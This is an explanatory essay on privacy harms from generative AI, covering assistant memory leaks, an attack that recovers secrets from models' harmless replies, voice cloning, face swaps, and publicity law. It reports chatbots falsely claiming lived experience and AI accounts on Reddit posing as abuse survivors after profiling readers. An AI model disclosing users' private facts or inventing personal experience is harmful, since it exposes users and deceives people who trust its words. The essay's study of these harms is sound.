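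All eight models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current assistants. Developers have begun to test for this themselves. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* evaluates contextual privacy, among other behaviours, mainly to prepare for future models that could expose data on the internet. Other researchers have reused the CIMemories data, though it has flaws. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided it for its main experiments because the public release lacks labels for a large part of the data and many entries make sense only beside others. For example, one profile introduces a man by name and then calls him "he" in later entries. Some of the labels may be missing because GPT-5's three characters disagreed on those pairs.

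### Secrets that show without being mentioned

DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact as revealed only if a message stated it in full, so "for health reasons" would not have counted. KC and colleagues give an example of the damage such a phrase could do. A cancer survivor lives in a country where the law lets survivors withhold an old diagnosis from insurers. She has told a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and she later asks it to help with an insurance form. The draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk.

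A human reader could spot those clues. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that readers would miss. They gave memories from CIMemories to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and collected its replies to routine tasks. They then trained a small language model to guess from a reply whether the memories included a given trait, such as a health condition or a financial event. They did this for 15 traits and compared the trained model with DeepSeek, used as an ordinary judge of the text.

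The researchers measured "advantage", the share of people with a trait whom a method correctly flags minus the share of people without it whom the method wrongly flags. The trained model scored 0.319 and the judge 0.058. The trained model flagged 63.8 per cent of people who had the trait, which implies that it also flagged about 32 per cent of those who didn't. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent. When the researchers adjusted the trained model to match that rate, it correctly flagged 14.0 per cent of people with the trait, compared with the judge's 8.2 per cent.

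This leakage is real, but it is poor evidence about any one person. If one user in twenty has a certain condition, a flag from the trained model raises the chance that a particular user has it from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, or to about 24 per cent at the cautious setting. Joanne's manager will not train a model on her e-mails, but an insurer or a recruiter that receives thousands of letters written by the same assistant might find even a weak signal useful.

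Fairoze and colleagues got their most dramatic results when they told eight models to keep a number secret and then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks. All eight refused every direct request for the number, but the researchers used the replies to the harmless tasks to recover every two-digit secret they tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Claude. They attribute this to suppression, meaning that a model avoids whatever it has to protect. If a model told to protect the number 47 produces many numbers but hardly ever 47, an observer can infer the secret from that gap.

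Stricter instructions made this worse. The researchers guessed 5.4 per cent of Claude's digits correctly when the instruction was terse, below the 10 per cent expected by chance, and 64.3 per cent when it was a long and emphatic confidentiality policy. The attack needs a lot of practice on the same model, and it works only if the instruction names the thing to protect. An instruction such as "never mention that I'm pregnant" does name it, but whether the attack would work as well on a pregnancy as on a four-digit number is an open question.

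### Facts assembled from separate conversations

Joanne might delete the entry about her pregnancy. By then the assistant's memory may also contain a question about folic acid, a standing Thursday appointment and the name of a clinic, and a model could infer the pregnancy from them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this danger, called MemJoin, in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the booking code of a programme in another. A public directory in a third session lists the code as counselling at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant mentions the counselling.

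MemJoin has 288 invented cases of this kind. In each, the sessions together connect the user to a sensitive service, a place and a date, but no session does so alone. Three language models checked each case. All three had to reject the connection when shown any single session, and at least two had to find it in the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and retrieved up to five items for a later task that didn't need that connection. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, wrote the answers and was told not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole connection.

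The disclosure rate ranged from 5.9 per cent with a memory system called LangMem to 13.9 per cent with one called A-Mem, compared with 22.9 per cent when the model received every past session word for word. Memory systems may leak less partly because they lose information. LangMem delivered all the pieces of the secret in only about 60 per cent of trials. But memory systems can also cause new leaks, since 15 of A-Mem's 40 disclosures occurred in cases where the full history had produced none.

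The small model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks to the researchers' standard with any of the six systems, so a more capable assistant might behave quite differently. It might have better judgement about what to leave out, but it would also be better at putting clues together. The study's other finding depends less on the model. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that removing only the clues that linked one session to another, while leaving the service, place and date visible, could change whether the model stated the secret. A safeguard that checks each memory for sensitive words as it is saved will therefore miss secrets of this kind, because a date and a booking code look harmless until something connects them.

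### Fine-tuning that weakens discretion

Companies often fine-tune a general model for a particular job, which can make it less discreet. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In the "control" answers, the assistant asked permission before looking in the user's e-mails or files. In the "helpful" answers, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. Neither set contained a privacy violation, because an office assistant may properly read its user's e-mails.

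The researchers fine-tuned six models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, on each set, then tested them on CIMemories and on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which a model has to choose what to share. On PrivacyLens, the helpful models' accuracy fell by an average of 70.2 per cent from its starting level. A fall of that size would take a model from nine correct choices in ten to fewer than three. On CIMemories, the average fall was 15 per cent. The control models lost less than 1.5 per cent.

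The large drop is perhaps unsurprising, because the helpful answers taught the models to use private material without asking. The smaller drops with ordinary data are more worrying. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 3,000 examples from a published collection of sympathetic conversations, and their PrivacyLens accuracy fell by 20 to 24 per cent. Customer support chats lowered it by 17 to 19 per cent, while school maths problems made almost no difference. The models' scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2 per cent. A company that tuned a chatbot to comfort bereaved parents could therefore run the usual safety tests, find nothing wrong, and release a kinder assistant that was less careful with what Joanne told it.

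### What disabled users wanted

None of these tests asked people where their own disclosures should go. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. The researchers recruited them mainly through disability organisations and online groups. Participants were aged 25 to 74, and eight reported more than one kind of disability. Taheri, who uses a wheelchair, interviewed each participant over Zoom for about an hour and told them about her own disability. Two researchers then coded all the transcripts.

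Participants usually told an assistant what they needed without naming their diagnosis. For example, someone might ask for places without stairs and never say why. They named a condition only for medical questions or when they expected the name to be useful to the assistant. Memory saved them from repeating themselves, and several had good reason to want it. But it also brought their disability into conversations where it wasn't relevant. Taheri had experienced this herself when an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated e-mails.

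People who thought of an assistant as a listener that doesn't judge told it more than they would tell a person, while those who thought of the company behind it told it less. A survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, found a similar split. Sixty per cent of respondents would rather have an AI tool than a human read them a sensitive document if the tool neither saved nor shared the image, but only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would if a technology company received the image.

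Participants wanted to control which tasks could draw on a disclosure, how long it lasted and who could see it, and to know where a stored fact had come from. They were less interested in a switch for each message, which four of the eight who discussed it rejected. The study interviewed only twelve people, many of them experienced with technology, so it can't show how common these wishes are, and the researchers don't claim that it does. But in the interviews people describe norms they live with themselves, which the benchmarks lack.

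### Whose norms?

That gap is the main complaint of Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*. They argue that research on language models has borrowed the vocabulary of contextual integrity without its core commitments. Of the nine works they reviewed, seven described flows with all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than as secrecy or minimal sharing. None judged flows by the actual norms of a social context or applied Nissenbaum's evaluation of flows that break a norm. Most substituted laws or survey answers for norms, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider both inadequate. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and patients may dislike the rule that doctors report certain diseases even though it serves public health.

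Their paper came out before CIMemories, which does better than most of the nine at treating privacy as appropriate flow. CIMemories doesn't label any fact as private in itself. A salary, for example, can be necessary to share with a bank but inappropriate to share with a landlord. However, it judges sharing by what a task needs, which is close to a rule of sharing as little as possible, and people often include unnecessary details in letters to their sisters without violating anyone's privacy. Each task specifies a recipient and a purpose, but the test omits another parameter, the terms on which the user first shared the stored facts. No one evaluates the norms either.

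Its weakest point is the source of its norms. GPT-5 decided them, and was also one of the eight models tested, with the second-lowest violation rate. The test's three characters come from surveys of individual preferences, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say are not norms. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about such things, but defend using a model by citing earlier findings that language models tend to agree with people about what is private, or to be stricter. If GPT-5 is stricter, though, most people would accept some of the messages counted as violations.

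Their best answer is that they scored only the clear cases. They dropped every pair on which a privacy fundamentalist and someone unconcerned about privacy would disagree, which left more than a third of the pairs unscored. One can see without a theory of norms that a benefits coordinator shouldn't receive a divorce case number. The strict rule for counting a fact as revealed also kept the violation rates down.

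This is a good defence of the worst examples, and it makes the benchmark useful for comparing models. It is less convincing for the percentages, because the unanimous judges were one model in three roles and may share blind spots that three real people wouldn't. Many tenants would say the suspended nursing licence, for example, is none of the landlord's business, while a landlord might reply that a tenant who has just lost her income should say so. Participants in Taheri and colleagues' study disagreed even about whether the assistant was a confidant or a company.

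Whether an assistant should mention Joanne's pregnancy also depends on timing, which no panel could label in advance. She plans to tell her manager once she is safely past nineteen weeks. The pregnancy doesn't belong in any letter to the depot before then, though it may belong in several afterwards. An assistant could get this right only if it had saved the part of her sentence about work not knowing, and updated that record when it stopped being true.

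## Copied words, cloned voices and invented experience

When Joanne's assistant writes to her manager, it is working for her, and she can switch its memory off. But anyone who finds her swimming video can use it to generate a speaker without her knowing. They can have a generated person say her words, or use her voice to say new ones. A chatbot can also tell a story like hers in the first person without copying her words or voice.

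| What the audience meets | What comes from Joanne | What is made up |
|---|---|---|
| An invented woman who recites Joanne's video | Her words and hesitations | The face, the voice and the claim to have lived it |
| Joanne's own footage with another face | Her words, voice, gestures and living room | The face and the name on the account |
| Her cloned voice in an advertisement | The sound of her voice | The words and the opinion |
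| A chatbot that says it lost a pregnancy too | At most a trace of her post, among thousands of others | The speaker and the loss |

### Real words, new speaker

In 2025 Ali Palmer, who lives in Dallas and posts on TikTok, made a video about a father who leapt from a Disney cruise ship to rescue his child. Another account then posted a video in which an AI-generated person told the story in her exact words. According to NPR's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken*, two accounts copied several people's words this way, including their stumbles and "ums". Palmer was used to spam accounts reposting her whole videos, but this was new to her, and she said it felt like "a violation of privacy".

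The thief took Palmer's way of telling the story. Privacy may seem the wrong word for this, because she had told the story publicly and the rescue had happened to another family. Joanne would lose more, because her video is about her own life. An invented woman would claim to have learned to swim as an adult, and a viewer who later found Joanne's original might think Joanne was the one who had copied.

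The two accounts had about 10,000 followers each and millions of views between them. Darren Linvill, who studies media forensics at Clemson University, told NPR that the best clue was the supposed speaker's voice, which changed from video to video. Someone who sees only one video can't notice the change. A retail worker in Montana noticed another copied monologue only because TikTok showed him two versions in a row. NPR couldn't find out who ran the accounts or how common the practice is.

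One easy way to make such a copy is to transcribe the video, keep the "ums", and have a text-to-speech program read the transcript. Another is voice conversion, which changes the sound of the speaker's voice but keeps the words, as *When voices can be cloned* explains.

A thief would copy Palmer's hesitations because listeners trust them. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short scam calls. Human speakers had recorded half of the calls, and a generator had produced the other half from the same scripts, with the same filler words. The listeners told human from machine only 37.5 per cent of the time, and they relied heavily on pauses and filler words to decide. The study is too small for the percentage to mean much.

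### Real footage, new face

Paige Davis, who makes videos for a living, learned from a friend and a follower that somebody had posted a clip with her voice, body, outfit and car. "Literally all she did was change the face," Davis told Tom's Guide in *Digital body snatchers*. Thousands of her followers reported the video, but the platform rejected every report within 48 hours.

Ashley Suarez, a model, found out in a similar way that someone was reusing her pictures. *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that's costing creators millions* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports that an account in the name of Elizabeth Reid posted them with a different face and made money from fans' gifts and from pornography. Suarez's followers recognized the background because she filmed most of her videos in her parents' home. Another such account gained 210,000 followers, about half as many as the woman whose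 footage it used had.

Automated matching misses both kinds of theft because it looks for copies of a file. A typical system reduces the pictures and soundtrack to short codes called fingerprints and compares them with those of earlier uploads. The copy of Palmer's video had new pictures and new sound, so neither fingerprint would match. To catch it, a platform would have to transcribe every video and compare the transcripts. That would work well on a word-for-word copy, since two people hardly ever stumble in the same places. But a thief could avoid detection by having a language model reword the script.

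A face swap changes the pictures enough to make automatic detection difficult, and searching for Davis's face won't find a video that no longer shows it. Her soundtrack should still match if the thief didn't alter it, but platforms use audio matching mostly to protect music and other registered works. TikTok also allows users to reuse one another's sound, and they do so constantly, so a matching soundtrack is weak evidence of theft. Sternlicht reports that platforms also used to reject complaints about face swaps because they considered the altered pictures new, "transformative" works.

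Palmer, Davis and Suarez all post for an audience, so they are only partly private individuals. Davis and Suarez also had followers who recognized the stolen footage and told them. If forty people have watched Joanne's video, a copy could reach a million viewers without anyone telling her.

### How a generator copies a voice

Cloning a voice starts with a reference recording. A program called a speaker encoder converts it into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent speech generator, gives the length of its list as 192 numbers. No single number stands for pitch or accent. Developers train the encoder on recordings of many people, adjusting it until recordings of one person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. The usual measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is

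similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. The answer is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

The embedding then goes into a text-to-speech model along with the new script. The model works much like a language model, except that it predicts codes for tiny slices of sound instead of words. It bases each prediction on the script, the sound produced so far and the embedding, so it is more likely to produce sounds that a speaker with that embedding would make. Engineers call this conditioning the model on the embedding. A decoder then turns the codes into audio.

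Many systems can also skip the embedding and put the encoded recording itself before the script. The copy then reproduces the speaker's rhythm and the room's acoustics as well as the voice. In pre-training, ZONOS3-Mini received one clip of a speaker and had to produce a second clip of the same speaker from that clip's transcript. This taught it to take the voice from the recording and the words from the script.

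Joanne's embedding would take up less than a kilobyte at four bytes per number. Anyone who had made one could keep using it after she deleted the video.

### How much audio a clone needs

A few seconds of audio are enough to make a recognizable copy of a voice, and using more than half a minute can make the copy worse. In tests for *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated clones on a five-point scale for resemblance to the original speaker. The average was 3.87 with two seconds of reference audio, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight. The method in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), which adds cloned voices to generated video, used clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds in training.

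*Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, measured similarity with embeddings instead. Similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute, nearly half the characters in the generated speech came out wrong. Loud background noise made the model skip between 29 and 49 per cent of the words. The program therefore picks the cleanest 20 seconds from any long upload, as it would from Joanne's six-minute video.

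### How often clones fool listeners

A voice clone can succeed by sounding like a particular person or merely by sounding human. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both, using clones of 220 ordinary Americans' voices. They made each clone with ElevenLabs, a cheap commercial service, from the speaker's answers to just two prompts.

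In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether one person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, the median listener answered "same person" in 83 per cent of trials. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11 per cent. In the second test, another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, so they mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes. If someone cloned Joanne's voice, some listeners might well doubt her own recorded denial.

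*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) repeated the identity test on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 celebrities. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for two real recordings of one speaker and 26 per cent for two different speakers of similar age and accent. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, where microphones and moods vary, so even a genuine voice often sounded like somebody else's. The 59 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that people have become better at detecting clones.

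Listeners in most of these trials did not recognize the speaker, and people judge familiar voices better. Joanne's sister might notice something wrong with a clone that would convince a neighbour. A stranger who hears the clone in an advertisement doesn't know Joanne's voice, but he may well believe that a real customer is talking. Tang and Groh point out that a bank's voice check could accept clones that human listeners would reject, because developers train such systems on who made a recording, not on what people hear. Practice doesn't seem to help listeners much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to real and generated speech after brief training, but their answers got no better.

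### Experts who never gave the advice

In August 2025 a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, that he was on TikTok, which he doesn't use. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) recounts that somebody had altered footage of his talk at a health conference so that he appeared to discuss the menopause, which is not his field. The fake professor described a supposed symptom called "thermometer leg", recommended a probiotic and claimed that women he worked with often slept better within weeks of taking it.

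The professor and the conference were real, but the advice was false and the patients he supposedly got it from were invented. One video had more than 365,000 views before TikTok banned the account, and some viewers replied with their own experiences, including one who wrote, "Exactly what I'm going through." The wife of one of the professor's friends almost believed it, until their daughter told her it was obviously fake.

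Taylor-Robinson could ask his university's press office for help, and voice actors whose voices are cloned can point to lost work, as the claimants in *Lehrman v. Lovo* did. A clone of Joanne's voice would be useful to an advertiser because a bus dispatcher with no public reputation sounds like an honest customer.

### Words for the dead

In 2023, TikTok accounts began posting videos in which murdered children appeared to describe their own deaths. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Social media accounts using AI videos of dead children* quotes one generated child as saying, "She stabbed me 14 times all over my body." The videos drew on real cases, but the children's words were invented. OODA Loop describes a video about a toddler killed in Mississippi in 2018 at 20 months old, too young to have told any such story. The video changed her first name, added a month to her age, and showed a white child although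 she was Black.

The changes were probably deliberate. Document Journal (2023) suggests that the accounts altered the children's faces to get round a TikTok ban on synthetic media. The changes would have made it harder for a platform to show that a video depicted a real child. Her family could still recognize the case from the way she died, and they then had to hear an invented child describe her death with details wrong.

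Those videos claimed to report what had happened, but more recent ones use the dead for jokes. An immigration officer shot and killed Renée Good in her car in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. Within a week, Mantzarlis (2026), in *‘Digital desecrations’*, counted more than 20 AI videos that impersonated her, including one in which she makes puns about her own death. Several scholars reminded him that people have mocked the dead for centuries. One of them, Julie Carpenter, thought AI was new in that it could move from depicting a dead person to "ventriloquizing" them. The puns in the video seem to come from Good herself, whereas a cruel cartoon plainly expresses the cartoonist's opinion.

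### Models that say they have been there too

A chatbot can also describe personal experiences that nobody had. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied two online communities for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias. They collected about 92,000 comments, prompted three language models to reply to the same posts as a peer would, and compared the models' replies with the comments.

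The carers' replies were much more personal. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2 per cent of them, compared with 1.7 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 per cent for Google's MedGemma and 0.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The carers also used at least twice as much language about the past. The models used "you" about twice as often as the carers did.

Goel and colleagues then read 1,000 of the human replies and sorted the stories in them into seven types:

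| Type of story | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Finding a way through doctors, care homes and insurance | 257 |
| Grief, often before the death | 193 |
| Advice from what the family had tried | 182 |
| Having been through something similar | 160 |
| Making guilt or anger feel normal | 66 |
| Learning to set limits | 58 |
| Warnings | 47 |

In one warning, which the researchers paraphrased to protect its author, a family thought turning off the stove was enough until the mother found another way to use it. Readers might not have thought of that risk. On a similar subject, GPT-4o-mini told a carer that her instincts to protect her mother from scams were "caring". The models were good at reassurance, but they had no experience of their own to share.

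Some replies claimed experience the model didn't have. Llama wrote "I've been in similar situations" and "I've been there too". Other replies used the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests that the model has a long relationship with the community. GPT-4o-mini generally avoided such claims. It wrote that many caregivers felt the same way, which is true and offers comfort without inventing personal experience.

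The researchers did not report how often the models claimed experience or ask carers what they thought of the replies. The models were small and had been instructed to sound like peers. The study therefore shows that such claims occur and differ between models, but it gives little indication of how often people meet them in current chatbots.

The claims matter because "I've been there" is evidence as well as comfort. When a member of Joanne's forum tells a newly bereaved woman that she lost a baby too and could sleep again by the summer, the woman learns that at least one person got through it. The same sentence from a chatbot gives her no evidence about how long grief lasts, though it may comfort her just as much until she finds out it was invented.

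### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Unlike carers who open a chatbot, members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView did not know that they were talking to a machine. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,500 comments there to find out how persuasive the models were.

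Many of the accounts claimed personal experience of what they were discussing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several. One account posed as a man who said that a 22-year-old woman had sexually exploited him when he was 15 and that he was "not especially traumatized". Another argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work in a domestic violence shelter.

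*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 42.9 per cent of them the account claimed an identity, such as a race, a profession or a history of abuse, and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and the researchers checked only 100 of its decisions about identity by hand. Jaidka and Ahmed add that most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority, although that comparison comes from earlier studies, not from the same threads.

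They also explain that for each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, had a model choose the best, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the reader's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the reader's old posts. Others came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas in the past. The researchers thus used members' own most persuasive writing to train a model to pass as one of them. The released archive does not show which comments this model wrote.

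The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologize for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defend the study. They argue that the study's importance to society justified it, that disclosure would have made it impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

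The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first refused to oppose publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks "minimal". According to Swissinfo, its ethics committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish and that the committee promised stricter reviews.

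The researchers were right that they couldn't test secret persuasion on people who knew about it, but they could have kept the test secret without having any account pose as an abuse survivor. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on its members.

### Is anyone in particular wronged?

The readers of those comments have a clear complaint, since the accounts deceived them and some of the accounts had profiled them first. It is harder to say whether the comments wronged any real survivor. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, distinguish invented personas from the impersonation of real people and observe that the personas do not directly target specific individuals.

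There is a good case that only the readers are victims. The man in the comment doesn't exist, so the comment neither exposes nor misquotes anyone. The model would almost certainly have written much the same thing if any one survivor's post had been left out of its training data. Novelists also absorb other people's accounts and write in the first person about things that never happened to them, and few people think this wrongs everyone they have read or listened to. But novels are labelled as fiction. If the account that posted the comment had said that an AI made up the story, nobody would have believed the story, and most of the objection would disappear.

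The argument about removing one post works for each survivor separately but not for all of them together, because a model that had never read any survivor's account could not have imitated one so well. The group may therefore have a complaint that no single member has, much as a village can object when a company drains its well, even if nobody can say whose water was taken.

The group loses credibility. Suppose a woman reads 20 accounts of pregnancy loss on Joanne's forum and learns that a generator wrote five of them, but not which five. She now has reason to trust each account only three-quarters as much as before. This harms the fifteen real mothers, who wrote in order to be believed. One of them, saltmarsh9, can't prove that she is real without giving up the pseudonym that protects her.

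Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's related idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when people disbelieve a speaker because of prejudice against a group she belongs to. The idea doesn't quite fit the doubting reader on Joanne's forum, who is only being careful and has nothing against bereaved women. It fits rape survivors better, since many people already doubt them and every invented survivor gives those people an excuse to disbelieve real ones.

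Invented members of a group can also misrepresent what the group thinks. The fake survivor said that his experience was not the same as a violent rape, and the fake Black man said that being Black was good for playing the victim. Survivors and Black men disagree among themselves about such matters, and a reader who took these comments as testimony would have mistaken two invented opinions for those of real people.

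So far, the evidence for lost credibility is mostly worry. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Those are reasonable questions, but nobody seems to have measured whether readers believed real survivors less after April 2025. The moderators could and did complain on the forum's behalf, but an individual like Joanne could not easily show how a slightly more suspicious public had harmed her.

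Goel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should help people find real caregivers' stories, shared with the caregivers' consent and clearly sourced, instead of inventing their own. This would address both complaints, although a source clear enough to convince a reader may also identify the caregiver.

The argument that no particular person is wronged also depends on how thoroughly the model has mixed its sources. If an invented mother says only that she lost a baby and felt alone, nothing in her story is recognizably Joanne's. But if she says she lost the baby at nineteen weeks and jokes that the hospital at least validated her parking, Joanne has the same complaint as Ali Palmer, even if the rest of the story draws on many other women's posts.

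## Right of publicity claims by people who are not famous

If an advertiser cloned Joanne's voice to sell a supplement, her most obvious claim in the United States would be under the right of publicity, which comes mostly from state law. The right began with plaintiffs who were no better known than Joanne, although people now associate it with film stars and athletes.

### Roberson and Pavesich

Around 1900, a flour company in New York State put a portrait of a teenager called Abigail Roberson on about 25,000 posters without asking her, under the slogan "Flour of the Family". People recognized her from posters in shops and saloons near her home, and she took to her bed with shock. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. The majority remarked that other people would have taken the poster as a compliment. They found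 no right of privacy in the common law and feared that creating one would lead to a flood of lawsuits.

The decision caused an outcry, and in 1903 the state legislature made it a minor crime and a civil wrong to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. That law survives as sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, and legislators later added the voice. (Alton Parker, who wrote the majority opinion, ran for president in 1904 and asked photographers to leave his family alone. Roberson pointed out in a public letter that by his own ruling he had no right to complain.)

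In Atlanta, an insurance company ran a newspaper advertisement with two pictures. One showed a sickly, badly dressed man who had failed to buy insurance. The other showed Paolo Pavesich, a healthy local artist, above a first-person statement that he had bought the company's insurance and now drew a dividend every year. He had never bought a policy from it. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), Georgia's Supreme Court unanimously recognized a right of privacy and allowed him to sue. It also accepted his libel claim, because friends who knew he had no policy would think he had lied, perhaps for money.

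If one replaces the photograph with a cloned voice and the insurance with a supplement, Pavesich's case is Joanne's.

### The turn toward celebrities

Famous people had difficulty basing claims on privacy. In 1941 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Davey O'Brien, a football star whose picture a brewery had put on its calendar, partly because he had sought publicity himself. Judge Jerome Frank recognised a right separate from privacy in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a dispute between two gum companies over pictures of baseball players. He reasoned that a player has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, which Frank called a "right of publicity", and can grant it exclusively to one company.

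A privacy claim compensates a person for hurt feelings, and she can't sell it. But a celebrity could license the new right of publicity, and courts increasingly treated it as property. In 1977 the US Supreme Court sided with Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, after a television station broadcast his whole act. The justices compared his interest to patents and copyrights, which give people a reason to invest in their work. That reasoning suits a performer but not Joanne, who didn't learn to swim in order to sell the story.

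### What a plaintiff must show today

The details vary by state. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case about cloned voices, the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, lists four elements for a claim in New York:

- the defendant used the plaintiff's name, portrait, picture or voice
- the use took place in New York
- it was for advertising or trade
- the plaintiff had not consented in writing.

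California has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, and a separate right that its courts developed. The statute covers knowing use of a person's identity on products or in advertising. A successful plaintiff receives at least $750 plus the defendant's profits from the use. The minimum mainly helps people whose names have little market value. But the loser pays the winner's legal fees, so Joanne would risk paying an advertiser's lawyers for the chance of a small award.

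States also disagree about whether a person's identity must be worth money before anyone uses it:

| State | Whom the law protects |
|---|---|
| New York (statute) | Any living person |
| California (statute) | Any person, with a minimum award |
| Tennessee (statute) | Every individual, and since 2024 expressly the voice |
| Georgia (court decisions) | Anyone |
| Ohio (statute) | People whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value |
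| Indiana (statute) | People whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value |
| Pennsylvania (statute) | People whose name or likeness has value built up through time, effort and money |

Georgia has stayed closest to Pavesich. In *Bullard v. MRA Holding* (2013), a company had put a woman's picture on the cover of a video, using footage from when she was 14. The Georgia Supreme Court ruled that she did not have to show that her image had been worth anything beforehand.

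Joanne lives in Ohio, where the statute offers between $2,500 and $10,000 to a plaintiff who can't prove her actual losses. She would first have to show that her voice has commercial value. Her best argument is that the advertiser chose to use it, but the advertiser could reply that many other voices would have worked equally well. Ohio courts also recognize the older privacy claim for appropriation, which might serve her better, though a judge may require some value for that claim too.

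Pennsylvania's definition is even harder for a private individual to meet, because she would struggle to show that she had invested time and money in making her voice valuable.

### When Facebook turned "likes" into advertisements

The best-known answer to the problem of value came from a case about ordinary Facebook users. In January 2011 Facebook introduced Sponsored Stories, paid advertisements that told people what their friends had "liked". Angel Fraley, who used the name Angel Frolicker on the site, clicked "Like" on a page for Rosetta Stone, a maker of language courses, to get a free demonstration. Her friends then saw an advertisement with her name and picture, Rosetta Stone's logo and the sentence "Angel Frolicker likes Rosetta Stone."

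She had clicked the button, so every part of that sentence was accurate in a narrow sense. But she clicked it to get a demonstration, and the advertisement presented the click as a recommendation.

In *Fraley v. Facebook*, Facebook argued that people who aren't celebrities must show that their endorsements already had commercial value. Judge Lucy Koh disagreed and let the main claims go ahead in December 2011. She relied partly on Facebook's own marketing claims. Mark Zuckerberg had called a trusted referral the "Holy Grail of advertising", and the plaintiffs alleged that a friend's endorsement made an advertisement worth two to three times as much. An unknown person's endorsement can therefore be valuable when it is shown to people who know them.

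Facebook also argued that what people liked was news to their friends and so fell under the statute's exception for news. Koh accepted that users may be newsworthy to their friends but held that this did not excuse using them in paid advertising.

Facebook settled for $20 million in 2013, and users who filed valid claims received about $15 each. There was no trial, so nobody tested how much Fraley's recommendation was worth.

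Koh's reasoning would help Joanne most if her cloned voice reached people she knows. An advertiser that plays it to strangers wants a voice that sounds like an honest customer, and many other voices would do. She could still point out that the advertiser saved the fee it would have paid a voice actor, which gives her claim a small monetary value.

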